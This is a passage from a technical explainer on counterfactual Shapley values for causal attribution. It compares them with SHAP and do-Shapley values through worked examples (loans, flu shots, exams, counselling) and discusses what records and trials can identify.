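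The same rule applies to the forest fire, where the interaction is negative. The joint effect is 0.47025 less than the sum of the two single effects. Subtracting half of this difference from each single effect again gives shares of 0.705 and 0.240. Lightning's single effect is about twice that of dryness, but its share is nearly three times as large because the same amount is subtracted from both.

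In the lawn example, the whole effect comes from the interaction. Suppose it rains on 1% of mornings and the sprinkler runs on 50%, independently. If it is raining with the sprinkler on, redrawing both inputs leaves the grass dry with probability 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and redrawing only one never does. Rain and sprinkler therefore get 0.2475 each, so both now count as causes. The rain gets no more credit than the sprinkler even though it is far more unusual, and making it rarer would raise both shares equally. When either cause would have been enough, the preference for abnormal causes that separates lightning from oxygen does not affect the ranking.

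An even split can also hide how a decision was made. For the woman with bad credit who applied to the bank that rejects all women, gender and credit each get half of their joint effect, even though the bank never looked at her credit. If 30% of applicants are men with good credit, each share is −0.15. The effects don't distinguish the input the bank used from the one it didn't, so dividing the joint effect can't do so either.

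*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) gives interactions between inputs their own scores. In the lawn example, this method could assign the whole effect to the pair. The explanation becomes longer, though, because ten inputs already form 45 pairs.

### Effects that cancel

An input that could not have changed the outcome in any unit that fits the evidence always gets a share of zero. The converse does not hold. Lee and colleagues show this with a linear chain, in which X₁ affects Y both directly and through X₂:

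X₁ = u₁

X₂ = γX₁ + u₂

Y = αX₁ + βX₂ + u₃

The unobserved factors are independent and average zero, so the ordinary value of each input is also zero on average. Suppose the actual values are x₁ and x₂. If X₁ comes first in the order, redrawing it changes the outcome by both routes, and its effect is (α + βγ)x₁. If X₂ comes first, it is already at its baseline value when X₁ changes. This closes the indirect route and leaves only αx₁. The share of X₁ is the average of the two:

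φ₁ = (2α + βγ)x₁/2.

X₁'s share is thus its direct effect plus half of its effect through X₂. The other half goes to X₂'s share. When α = −βγ/2, X₁'s share is zero for every x₁, although its direct effect is αx₁ and its total effect is −αx₁.

Suppose a shop's discount costs money on each sale but brings in customers. All quantities are measured from their ordinary levels, with α = −1, γ = 1 and β = 2. One unit of extra discount directly costs one unit of profit and brings in one extra customer, who is worth two. In total the discount raised profit by 1, but with the number of customers held at its ordinary level it would have lowered profit by 1, so its share is zero. If nothing else affected the number of customers that day, that number gets a share of 1, the entire gain. An owner who read only the shares would conclude that the discount made no difference, even though it brought in the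 extra customer.

Lee and colleagues point out that exact cancellation is a coincidence. In the space of all possible models, those where an input has an effect but gets a share of exactly zero have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost surely not be one of them. But shares close to zero are not rare in the same way, and an analyst who estimates a share from data can seldom tell a small share from zero.

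To remedy this, they report both the mean of each input's generalized direct effects, which is the ordinary share, and the variance of those effects. Both are taken over the order, the baseline unit and the actual unit. If both are zero, then every generalized direct effect that can occur is zero, and the input did nothing. The discount's effect is 1 − x₁' in one order and −(1 − x₁') in the other, where x₁' is the redrawn discount. If the discount ordinarily has a variance of 1, its effects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, which shows that nonzero effects have cancelled in the mean.

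Reporting the variance alongside the mean makes the explanation harder to read. The explanation is still parsimonious by Lee and colleagues' definition, because the number of figures per input is fixed at two, but the variances do not sum to anything useful or show an effect's direction. A high variance also does not by itself show that positive and negative effects cancelled. In the forest fire example, lightning has a variance of about 0.21 although it never reduced the chance of a fire, because its effect is 1 in some combinations of order, baseline and unit, and 0 in others. Lee and colleagues therefore use only the mean to rank causes.

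The variance is also harder to compute than the mean. The mean requires only the average of each potential outcome among the cases that fit the evidence, while the variance also depends on how pairs of potential outcomes for the same unit are related. For the shop, it would be more informative to report that the discount had a total effect of +1 and a direct effect of −1, but then someone must choose which of the many generalized direct effects to report.

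### How the work grows with the number of inputs

Reporting one number per input still requires a large calculation. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders. An input's contribution depends on which inputs came before it but not on their order, so the analyst needs only the 1,023 natural total effects. Each further input roughly doubles that number. Thirty inputs require more than a billion effects, each an average over baseline units and over the units that fit the evidence.

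The usual solution is to sample some of the orders. One random order of k inputs requires only k natural total effects and gives an estimate of every share. By the telescoping sum, these estimates add up to exactly the right total, even when the individual shares are still far off. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that if the inputs fall into groups that contribute separately to the total, a single order also gives each group the correct sum. Pairing each order with its reverse also helps. When inputs interact only in pairs, averaging one order and its reverse gives every share exactly, because each member of a pair comes last in one of the two orders and is credited with the interaction there.

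The causal diagram can also reduce the number of effects to compute. If the inputs form a chain in which each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, then changing several of them has the same effect as changing only whichever of them is nearest the outcome. A chain of ten inputs therefore has ten different effects instead of 1,023. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all such redundancies and computes exact shares in time proportional to the number of distinct cases. With d inputs, this number ranges from d to 2^d, and it was usually below the maximum in the real datasets the paper examined. The paper uses interventional quantities, but the redundancy holds within every unit, so it also applies to natural total effects. The diagram doesn't reduce the computation when every input has its own arrow to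 the outcome, as when a lending program reads each item on a form directly.

When the inputs are a sequence of actions, each subset requires a fresh run through the sequence, and a hundred actions have more than 10^30 subsets. Li and colleagues divide the reward from one episode of reinforcement learning among the program's actions. For each subset, they replay the episode with those actions replaced by baseline ones. As long as the replay is in the same state as the actual episode, they keep the other actions as they were. Once it reaches a different state, they draw new actions from the program's policy. Drawing new actions assumes that the random choices made in the actual episode carry no information about those the program would have made in states it did not reach.

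Lee and colleagues don't settle whether the method scales to many inputs. They explain image classifiers by a few named variables, such as the hue of a digit or whether a person is smiling. Their digit images have 28 × 28 pixels, so treating each pixel as an input would produce 2^784 subsets.

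## How its explanations differ from those of other attribution measures

Counterfactual Shapley values are one of several kinds of Shapley value. Shapley's average works with any rule that scores each set of inputs, and each rule produces a different kind, as *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) explains. The best-known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed a causal version in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), arguing that people tend to reason about the world causally. Jung and colleagues extended that version to real-world outcomes, such as whether customers stay with a company, where nobody can run a model to see what other inputs would have produced. They called the result do-Shapley values.

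### What each measure averages

Write x_S for the values that the inputs in a set S actually had. The three measures score the set as follows:

- SHAP: E[Y | x_S], the average outcome among cases that happen to have those values.
- do-Shapley values: E[Y; do(x_S)], the average outcome if somebody gave every case those values.
- Counterfactual Shapley values: NTE(S, Y | e), the actual outcome minus the outcome expected after a redraw of those inputs, among the cases that fit the evidence.

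SHAP, do-Shapley and counterfactual Shapley values correspond, respectively, to Pearl's levels of seeing, doing and imagining. SHAP and do-Shapley values start at the population average, add the case's inputs one at a time, and end at the expected outcome for a case with those inputs, which may differ from the outcome that occurred. Counterfactual Shapley values start at the outcome that occurred and redraw the inputs one at a time.

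The loan example shows the difference when the guarantor is the only input. There are then no orders to average over, and the whole amount is attributed to the guarantor. The program approves 55% of all applicants and 90% of those with a guarantor, and it would approve 70% if everyone had one.

| Applicant | SHAP | do-Shapley | Counterfactual Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, approved | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
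| Guarantor, refused | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| No guarantor, approved | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0 |
| No guarantor, refused | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

The SHAP values are the largest because they include the confounding. Neither SHAP nor the do-Shapley value depends on the program's decision. A refused applicant with a guarantor must have a file too weak to be approved even with one, yet both measures give the guarantor the same positive value as for an approved applicant.

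Part of this contrast disappears when the inputs completely determine the outcome, as an image's pixels determine a classifier's output. The expected outcome then equals the actual outcome, so all three measures divide the same total, though they can still divide it differently.

### Sharks, flu shots and exams

Lee and colleagues use three small examples to argue against the older measures. One, from Dominik Janzing and colleagues, concerns an ice-cream business. In half of all months, an unobserved factor, such as hot weather, raises both shark attacks and ice-cream sales, and profit is high exactly when sales are. This month all three are high. The problem is to determine how much the shark attacks contributed to the profit.

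The SHAP value of the shark attacks is 1/4, the average of their contributions over the two possible orders. If the attacks come first, the expected profit rises from 1/2 to 1, because a month with many attacks is sure to have high ice cream sales. If the sales come first, the attacks add nothing. The do-Shapley and counterfactual Shapley values are both 0, because increasing the number of shark attacks would not increase ice cream sales.

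This example counts against only one version of SHAP. Another common version, marginal SHAP, keeps the inputs in S at their actual values, draws the others from their ordinary distribution independently of S, and runs the model on the result. Jung and colleagues note that it matches the do-Shapley value when the analyst can run the model and the inputs don't affect one another. Both conditions hold here, so marginal SHAP also gives the sharks 0.

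In the flu example, Alice had a flu shot and caught the flu anyway. Lee and colleagues code flu as Y = 0 in the story but as Y = 1 in the probabilities. The figures below use Y = 1. Out of 100 people, 9 would avoid the flu with or without the shot, 90 would catch it only without the shot, and 1 would catch it either way. One person in ten gets the shot, independently of which group they are in.

The flu rate is 1% among people who had the shot and 82% overall, so SHAP gives the shot −0.81. There is no confounding, so the do-Shapley value is also −0.81. But Alice had the shot and still fell ill, which means she is among the 1% of people who would have caught the flu with or without it. The shot's counterfactual Shapley value for her is therefore 0.

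The do-Shapley value of −0.81 is better seen as the answer to a different question than as a mistake. It is what someone could have said about Alice's shot before learning that she fell ill. Among vaccinated people who stayed well, 90 in 99 would have fallen ill without the shot, and a redraw would have left them unvaccinated nine times in ten, so their counterfactual value is about −0.82. Averaging the counterfactual values over the 99% of vaccinated people who stay well and the 1% who don't gives −0.81.

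In the exam example, study habits confound the effect of sleep on the exam score. Half the students have good study habits, and these are also the students who sleep well the night before the exam. A quarter of all students score high regardless of their habits and sleep, and another quarter score low regardless. The rest score high if they have good habits, sleep well, or both. The exam score determines the course result. Alice slept well, scored high and did well in the course.

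Sleeping well makes a difference only to students with poor habits, and Alice is not one of them, so her good sleep gets a counterfactual Shapley value of 0 and her exam score gets the full 0.5. SHAP and the do-Shapley value both give her sleep 0.125, because good sleep raises the expected result from 0.5 to 0.75 if it comes first in the order and adds nothing if the exam score comes first.

The contrast is sharper for a classmate who slept badly, scored low and did badly, a case that follows from the same model:

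| Student | SHAP value of sleep | do-Shapley value | Counterfactual Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slept well, scored high | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Slept badly, scored low | −0.125 | 0 | −0.167 |

Two thirds of the students in the classmate's position would have scored high after a good night's sleep, but the do-Shapley value of their bad night is 0. Making every student sleep badly would change no results, because students with good habits don't need the sleep and the others already sleep badly. Yet the do-Shapley value of sleep is positive for Alice, whom it didn't help. Marginal SHAP gives sleep 0 for everyone because the course result depends directly only on the exam score, which is right for Alice but wrong for many of her classmates.

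### Three requirements and the methods that meet them

Lee and colleagues turn these examples into formal requirements for any method that assigns numbers to inputs:

- Causal admissibility, or no credit without causation. If changing an input could not have changed the outcome in any unit that fits the evidence, whatever the other inputs were, then it must get zero.
- Causal explanatory power, or credit where there is causation. An input must get a non-zero value whenever some admissible method would give it one. In the weak form of this requirement, exceptions may occur in a vanishingly small share of all possible models.
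- Causal normality, or more credit to unusual causes. Take two models in which an input has the same effects. If the values that would have lowered the outcome are more common in one of them, the input must get a higher value there.

They prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three, with explanatory power in its weak form because effects can cancel. Their table of other methods looks like this:

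| Method | Admissibility | Explanatory power | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | no | no |
| LIME | yes | no | no |
| SHAP | no | yes, qualified | yes, qualified |
| Causal and do-Shapley values | no | yes, qualified | yes, qualified |
| Accounts of actual causation | yes | yes | no |
| Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency | yes | no | no |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | yes | yes | yes |

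Integrated gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual case. LIME fits a simple linear model to the model's predictions near the case. LIME's entry under admissibility conflicts with the exam example, where Lee and colleagues say LIME gives Alice's sleep a non-zero value.

The requirements are reasonable, but two of them already assume that an explanation must be counterfactual. Suppose that in a second population, 8 people in 100 would escape the flu either way, 91 would catch it only without the shot, and 1 would catch it only with the shot. The flu rates are still 1% with the shot and 91% without, but here the shot caused Alice's flu, and its counterfactual Shapley value is 0.9 instead of 0. A method that uses only the two rates must give the same answer for both populations. If that answer is zero, the method lacks explanatory power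 in the second population; otherwise, it is inadmissible in the first. No purely interventional measure could therefore meet both requirements, and someone who wanted to explain a prediction rather than an event would have no reason to accept them.

The requirements are also too weak to single out this measure among counterfactual ones. An average that gave some orders of the inputs more weight than others would also meet them, as long as every order had some weight. By contrast, Jung and colleagues proved that do-Shapley values are the only measure that satisfies the four requirements they set.

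Normality was inspired by Kahneman's observation that people prefer unusual causes of an event to ordinary ones, but it is a weaker requirement because it only compares one input across two models. The equal shares given to rain and the sprinkler for the wet lawn therefore don't violate it, even though rain is much rarer.

### When the question is what to do next

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to have the shot next winter. Her last shot made no difference, but that is a poor guide if next winter's virus and her exposure to it will be different. She needs to know the shot's interventional effect on people in general, which is to cut the risk from 91% to 1%. Even the do-Shapley value of −0.81 slightly understates this effect, because its comparison population includes people who have the shot anyway.

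Institutions usually need to know how a change would affect a population. A school that persuaded all its students to sleep well before exams would raise the share with high scores from 50% to 75%, so it would have reason to try even though sleep made no difference for Alice. Jung and colleagues give the example of a video streaming company that has data on sales calls, discounts, bug reports and other features, and wants to know how many customers would stay if it changed them. Conditioning on how one past customer behaved would narrow the population to the wrong group for that decision.

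Some questions about the future are counterfactual, however. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) sorts the questions people ask about AI systems by Pearl's levels. It classes questions about how a model turns inputs into outputs as interventional, and questions about why it made a particular decision as counterfactual. It also classes "How can I change my loan rejection?" as counterfactual, although that question is about what to do next.

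In the loan example, if an applicant refused without a guarantor reapplies with the same file and a guarantor, the chance of approval is 0.375, because the refusal has ruled out a strong file. For a new applicant, adding a guarantor raises the chance of approval by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. Which number is useful depends on whether the unobserved factors of the past case carry over to the next one, as a credit file mostly does and exposure to a virus mostly doesn't.

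### Two experiments with image classifiers

Lee and colleagues also compared the three measures on image classifiers. For each experiment, they specified a causal model, generated data from it and trained two classifiers, one standard and one built to ignore a misleading cue. They then checked which measures distinguished the two classifiers.

The first experiment added colour to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each digit had its own range of hues, so hue was a strong clue to the digit. Higher digits also had stronger colour, and zeros were entirely white. The standard classifier saw the coloured images, while the robust one converted them to greyscale first. On 60,000 images from the original model, the standard classifier's accuracy was 1.0 and the robust one's was 0.994. On 60,000 more with every hue shifted halfway round the colour wheel, the robust classifier stayed at 0.994,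 but the standard one fell to 0.181, not far above the 0.1 of random guessing, which shows that it relied on hue.

SHAP gave identical attributions for the two classifiers. This is expected because both classify almost every unshifted digit correctly, so their records of hue, digit and prediction are nearly the same. The do-Shapley values for hue did differ: they were zero under the greyscale classifier and positive under the standard one. But under the standard classifier they were positive even for the white zeros, where hue is invisible. In the constructed model, colour strength follows the digit originally drawn, so setting the digit to 0 across all images produces coloured zeros, which the actual images never contain.

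The counterfactual Shapley value of hue was 0 under the greyscale classifier. For white zeros under the standard classifier, Lee and colleagues report ranges that all contain 0, and they count this as a correct result. However, a range that contains 0 shows only that there may be no effect.

The second experiment used CelebA-HQ, a collection of photographs of celebrities, and classifiers that detect an open mouth. In the constructed model, half the people smile. The mouth is open exactly when the person smiles in 90% of cases, always closed in 5% and always open in 5%. The robust classifier learned from reweighted data in which smiling and open mouths were independent. (The main text describes both classifiers as LeNet networks, an early design for reading digits, while the appendix calls them diffusion-based.)

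One test image shows the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. In this model, a closed mouth on a smiling face means the smile had no influence on the mouth, so the smile's attribution under the robust classifier should be zero. Only the counterfactual Shapley value was indistinguishable from zero; SHAP and the do-Shapley value were both positive. Under the standard classifier, which could use the smile as a clue, all three were positive.

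Lee and colleagues then took 20 images from each of the four combinations of smile and mouth, and tested whether the value of smiling was positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The signs of the SHAP and do-Shapley values generally did not distinguish the classifiers. The signs of the counterfactual values differed between the classifiers (p < 0.001) in the two groups where smile and mouth did not match. In these groups, smiling had no effect on the mouth under the model.

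This shows that the measures differ in practice and not only in toy examples, but it is weak evidence about which explanations people would find useful. Lee and colleagues built the causal models themselves and describe no test with human users. The "intuitions" that the counterfactual values match belong to Alice and Bob, two fictional engineers who reason from those same models. The face model also gives each unit four photographs, one for each combination of smile and mouth, without requiring that they show the same person, so redrawing a smile may change the whole face.

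### Other measures that look back from the outcome

Several other methods also start from an outcome that has already occurred. LEWIS, a system that Sainyam Galhotra, Romila Pradhan and Babak Salimi published in 2021, explains an algorithm's decisions using the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for a change from one chosen value of an input to another, within a group that shares chosen features. Unlike the natural total effect, these probabilities don't depend on how unusual the input's actual value was. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind miss causes that work only in combination, as in the wet lawn example.

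Scores for necessity and sufficiency suit outcomes with two values. *Assessing the Causes of Continuous Effects by Posterior Effects of Causes* (2024) extends the approach to continuous outcomes such as blood pressure or body weight. Its posterior total effect is the average difference between the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it, taken over the cases that fit the evidence. If the cause was present, multiplying the posterior total effect by the probability that the cause is absent in the population gives the natural total effect.

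That factor can change the ranking. Suppose lack of exercise raised a patient's blood pressure by 12 points and heart disease raised it by 8. The posterior total effect ranks lack of exercise first. If 60% of people don't exercise and 5% have heart disease, the natural total effects are 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 and 8 × 0.95 = 7.6, so heart disease ranks first. A doctor deciding what to treat would want the posterior total effects.

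*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) is about populations rather than single cases, and measures how much of the variation in an outcome involves an input, alone or together with others. The paper also criticizes Shapley values because an input's share depends on which other inputs are included. In its example, adding education lowers the Shapley value of a person's sex by half of the interaction between the two. Likewise, in the forest fire, lightning's Shapley value is 0.9405 if it is the only input and 0.705 once dryness is added, while its natural total effect is the same in both cases.

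Urbaniak and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Amit Sharma and colleagues in which the counterfactual Shapley average uses a single fixed reference case instead of a natural baseline, so someone must again choose the comparison by hand.

Urbaniak and colleagues' measure, probabilistic causal impact, repeatedly picks a set of candidate causes and a set of other variables, called witnesses, which it holds at their actual values. It then runs the causal model once with the candidate causes at their actual values and once with alternative values, and scores how far the outcome persists in the first run and changes in the second. Holding the witnesses fixed is meant to keep causal paths inactive if they were inactive in the actual case.

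Urbaniak and colleagues test it on a less rigid version of the bank that discriminates against women. Half the applicants are women and half have good credit. This bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It approves all men who pass the check, 90% of women who pass, and 5% of men who fail. The bank rejects a woman with bad credit. It probably never checked her credit, so Urbaniak and colleagues think her gender should get more of the blame.

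Their paper gives figures for most of the measures below, and the counterfactual Shapley values are calculated from the definition. With good credit, she would have had an 18% chance of a loan. A man with her credit would have had a 4.5% chance, and a man with good credit a 90% chance. Redrawing her gender alone therefore yields a loan with probability 0.0225, redrawing her credit alone with probability 0.09, and redrawing both with probability 0.281. Splitting the interaction evenly gives counterfactual Shapley values of 0.107 for gender and 0.174 for credit.

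| Contribution to the refusal | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Causal impact, no witness | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Causal impact, failed check as witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Gender ranks first only in the last row. The counterfactual Shapley values equal the SHAP values because this bank never lends to women with bad credit, so the refusal reveals nothing about the unobserved factors. Replacing SHAP values with counterfactual ones therefore doesn't improve the explanation in this case. The three requirements of Lee and colleagues don't expose the problem, because the applicant's credit could have mattered under other circumstances.

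Urbaniak and colleagues set four requirements: a method should rest on interventions, take account of which routes were active in the case at hand, handle all kinds of variables, and be practical to compute. In their table, too, only their own measure, causal impact, meets every requirement. It would not meet those of Lee and colleagues, because it averages over every set of candidate causes that contains the input, so an input with no influence gets credit from the sets it shares with a real cause. With the settings of the bank example, shark attacks would get a positive score for the month's ice-cream profits.

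## What observation and ordinary experiments can recover

The natural total effects so far were all calculated from a complete causal model, which an analyst almost never has. An analyst usually has a set of records and perhaps a randomized trial, which together determine most of the formula but not all of it.

### The one term that is missing

Take a case in which the input was x' and the outcome was y'. By the definition, the effect is

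NTE(X, Y | x', y') = y' − Σ_x P(x) E[Y_x | x', y'].

The case itself supplies y', and the records supply the weights P(x). By the consistency rule, the term with x = x' is also known, because the outcome is then y' again. Taking it out of the sum leaves

NTE(X, Y | x', y') = Σ_{x ≠ x'} P(x) (y' − E[Y_x | x', y']).

If the outcome is binary, the only unknown is P(y_x | x', y'), the probability of outcome y under a value x that the input did not have, among cases that match the evidence. Raghavan and Bareinboim take the formula apart in this way for an auditor who is checking an AI system that issues speeding tickets. If the system ticketed the driver of a red car, the missing number is the share of such drivers who would also have got a ticket in a car of another colour. (They give the first term of the formula as the population average E[Y], which is correct only when there is no evidence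 about the case.)

The missing number is one minus the probability of necessity for the successful loan applicant with a guarantor, and the probability of sufficiency for a refused applicant without one. These numbers came only from the full table, not from the lender's records.

How much of this an analyst can recover depends on how much evidence the question includes.

### No evidence about the case

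Without evidence, the formula becomes E[Y] − Σ_x P(x) E[Y_x]. Records give E[Y] and the weights P(x), and a trial that tests every value of X gives each E[Y_x], so the two together are enough to compute the effect.

Raghavan and Bareinboim made up a data set about a drug rehabilitation programme in which an experienced officer decides which participants get intensive counselling from a specialist (X = 1). Success (Y = 1) means overcoming the addiction within six months. The officer sends 85% of participants to counselling. Of those counselled, 15% succeed, compared with 35% of the others. In a randomized trial, the success rate is 22.5% with counselling and 60.5% without.

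The success rate in the records is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.18. After a redraw it would be 0.85 × 0.225 + 0.15 × 0.605 = 0.282. The effect is therefore −0.102, so a lottery that sent the same share of people to counselling would have a success rate 10.2 percentage points higher than the officer's.

This number measures how well the officer matches counselling to people, and does not explain any individual's outcome. For a binary input, it equals the covariance between X and the individual effect of X, which is positive when the input tends to go to the people it helps most. It was zero for the loan data because half of the borderline applicants have a guarantor, the same share as in the whole population. It would also be zero if doctors assigned a drug by coin toss, however effective the drug was.

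### Only the input is known

Suppose next that we know what the officer decided for a participant, but not how the participant fared. The missing term is now P(y_x | x'), called the effect of treatment on the treated. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives the example of a patient who accepted a painful dose of serum and wonders what the chances of recovery would have been on a lower one. The patient can't rely on the average result of the lower dose in a trial, because patients who get the high dose may respond differently from patients in general.

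For a binary input, there is a way round the problem. Everybody in the population naturally has either x or x'. For those who have x, the outcome under x is the one in the records. So

P(y_x) = P(x, y) + P(x') P(y_x | x').

The trial gives P(y_x) and the records give P(x, y) and P(x'). Solving for the remaining term gives

P(y_x | x') = (P(y_x) − P(x, y)) / P(x').

Of the participants the officer did not send to counselling, the share who would have succeeded with it is (0.225 − 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.15 = 0.65. Suppose there are 2,000 participants. The trial implies that 450 of them would succeed if everyone had counselling. The officer sends 1,700, of whom 255 succeed. The other 195 successes must come from the 300 the officer does not send, a success rate of 65%. The same steps with the other trial result show that 65% of the participants sent to counselling would have succeeded without it.

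| Officer's decision | Success with counselling | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1,700 people) | 15%, from records | 65%, computed |
| No counselling (300 people) | 65%, computed | 35%, from records |

The officer gets both groups wrong. Given only the decision, the natural total effect is 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.65) = −0.075 for a participant sent to counselling and 0.85 × (0.35 − 0.65) = −0.255 for one not sent. Averaged over the two groups, these give the earlier −0.102.

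Raghavan and Bareinboim list the two computed figures as results of a special experiment in which researchers note the officer's choice before randomizing. When the input is yes-or-no, an ordinary trial and the records together can provide both figures.

Dividing by P(x') magnifies errors, so if the trial's 22.5% is off by one percentage point, the 65% is off by almost seven. The trial and the records must also describe the same population. If only the most motivated participants volunteer for the trial, the subtraction mixes two different groups, and the analyst cannot tell from the answer unless it falls below 0 or above 1.

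With three or more input values, the method usually fails. Suppose 20 of 100 participants get no counselling, 30 get group sessions and 50 get individual sessions, and 15 of those 50 succeed. A trial shows that 40 of the 100 would succeed if all had individual sessions. The other 25 successes would come from the first two groups, but the data don't show how many would come from each. Perhaps all 20 people without counselling would succeed with individual sessions, or none would. Shpitser and Pearl note that trials do not give the effect of treatment on the treated in general, but that a causal diagram can sometimes supply the missing information.

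A suitable diagram can even make the trial unnecessary. One way is to adjust for observed variables Z that account for all the confounding. More exactly, X must not affect any of them, and together they must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Shpitser and Pearl show that then

P(y_x | x') = Σ_z P(y | z, x) P(z | x').

If the loan analyst could see each file's grade, they could calculate the answer directly. Of the applicants without a guarantor, 20% have strong files, 30% borderline and 50% weak. With a guarantor, the program approves every strong or borderline file and no weak ones, so it would approve half of these applicants if they had one. The trial route gives the same answer, (0.7 − 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.5.

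Another method works even when the confounding is hidden. Suppose the dose of serum affects recovery only through the serum level in the blood, which doctors measure, and no hidden factor behind the dose or the recovery also affects that level. An analyst can then estimate how patients on the high dose would have fared on the lower dose by taking their recovery rate at each blood level and averaging those rates, weighted by how often the lower dose produces each level. In symbols, P(y_x | x') = Σ_z P(y | z, x') P(z | x), where x is the lower dose, x' is the high dose, y is recovery and z is the blood level.

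Shpitser and Pearl give an exact test for when records alone identify the effect of treatment on the treated. The effect is identified if and only if, in the part of the diagram that leads to the outcome, no chain of two-headed arrows connects X to a variable that X directly affects. In one of their examples, the records identify P(y; do(x)) but not the effect of treatment on the treated. The latter is harder to identify because learning which value a patient naturally had gives information about the hidden factors.

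### The outcome is known too

A why-question always includes the outcome. Try the same subtraction for a participant who had no counselling and did not succeed. There are now three groups to add up:

P(Y_1 = 1) = P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 1) P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0) P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

The last two conditional probabilities are both unknown, and we still have only one equation. Of the 300 participants without counselling, 105 succeeded and 195 failed. We know that 195 of the 300 would have succeeded with counselling, but not which ones. They could be the 195 who failed, in which case counselling would have helped everyone who failed and harmed everyone who succeeded. Or they could include all 105 who succeeded, in which case it would have helped only 90 of those who failed.

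A larger trial would not help, because it never shows both potential outcomes of the same person.

### The impossibility theorem

Records alone are even less informative. Lee and colleagues prove in their Explanatory Impossibility Theorem that if all variables are binary and every combination of their values occurs, the observational distribution "yields no information" about any counterfactual Shapley value. With a single input, the Shapley value is the natural total effect, and two models are enough to prove the result.

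The loan records contain four groups. Here are two models of how the program treats them:

| Group in the records | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, approved (45) | approves only with a guarantor | approves either way |
| Guarantor, refused (5) | refuses either way | refuses either way |
| No guarantor, approved (10) | approves either way | approves either way |
| No guarantor, refused (40) | refuses either way | refuses either way |

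Both models reproduce the recorded decision for every applicant under the guarantor status that applicant actually had. They differ only in the decisions they assign under the other status, which nobody observed. For an approved applicant with a guarantor, the probability of necessity is 1 in Model A and 0 in Model B. The natural total effect is 0.5 in A and 0 in B. If some of the 45 applicants follow Model A and the rest follow Model B, every value in between is possible too.

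Whatever the loan numbers are, records of the same two variables fit both a model like A, where the effect is P(X = 0), and a model like B, where the effect is zero.

Lee and colleagues' own proof handles several inputs at once. Their first model works like Model A. Their second, as printed, mistakenly gives a positive outcome to every case in which all the inputs are present, so it can't match records in which some of those cases were negative. Model B avoids this mistake when there is one input.

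The records give some information about the effect itself, although they give none about the probability of necessity, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The effect is this probability multiplied by P(X = 0), which the records supply. So when X = 1 and Y = 1, the effect can't exceed P(X = 0), whatever the mechanism. In the fire that needed lightning and oxygen, an investigator who knew nothing about combustion could still cap the effect of oxygen at 0.01. Records alone can therefore rule out a very common input as a large part of the explanation, but they can't show that a rare input contributed anything.

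The theorem applies only to records, and a trial would distinguish Model A from Model B. If no applicant had a guarantor, the program would approve 10% of applicants in Model A and 55% in Model B. The true figure is 40%, so a trial would show that both models are wrong.

### Two models that no trial can separate

Lee and colleagues give another pair of models that agree on every trial as well, even though neither has confounding. In both, X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X₂ comes next, and the outcome Y copies X₂.

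In the first model, X₁ is a trader's choice to buy a stock (1) or bet against it (0). The price is equally likely to rise or fall. X₂ is 1 if the trader makes money, either by buying before a rise or by betting against the stock before a fall. Logicians call this pattern XOR, or "exclusive or". In the second model, X₁ is the toss of an unrelated coin, and X₂ is 1 with probability 1/2 whichever way the coin lands.

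| | Half of the cases | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| XOR model | gain if X₁ = 1, loss if X₁ = 0 | loss if X₁ = 1, gain if X₁ = 0 |
| Coin model | gain either way | loss either way |

Both models produce the same records, in which X₁ and X₂ behave like two independent fair coins. Trials also give the same results in both models: setting X₁ to either value produces a gain half of the time, setting X₂ determines Y and does not affect X₁, and setting both adds no further information.

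Suppose X₁, X₂ and Y are all 1. In the XOR model, the price must have risen, so the opposite choice would have lost money. A redraw reverses the choice half the time, so the natural total effect of X₁ is 1/2. In the coin model, a redraw of X₁ never changes the outcome, so its effect is 0. Buying the stock is a sensible explanation for the profit and the coin is an absurd one, but an analyst cannot determine which model applies from any amount of this data.

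Lee and colleagues report 1/2 and 0 as the Shapley values of X₁. The first should be 1/4. There are two orders of redrawing. If X₁ comes first, it contributes 1/2, but if X₂ comes first, it has already fixed the outcome and X₁ contributes nothing. The average is 1/4. Their calculation also assumes that a redraw of X₁ always turns the gain into a loss, when half of the redraws return the original choice. Correcting this doesn't affect their argument:

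| | Share of X₁ | Share of X₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR model | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Coin model | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total is the same in both models. What the data leave open is how to divide it.

SHAP and do-Shapley values give X₁ exactly zero in both models because it has no effect on average. Lee and colleagues argue that the correct output here is a range of possible values rather than a single value of zero. A range is right for a question about this particular profit, but not for one about whether traders should generally buy.

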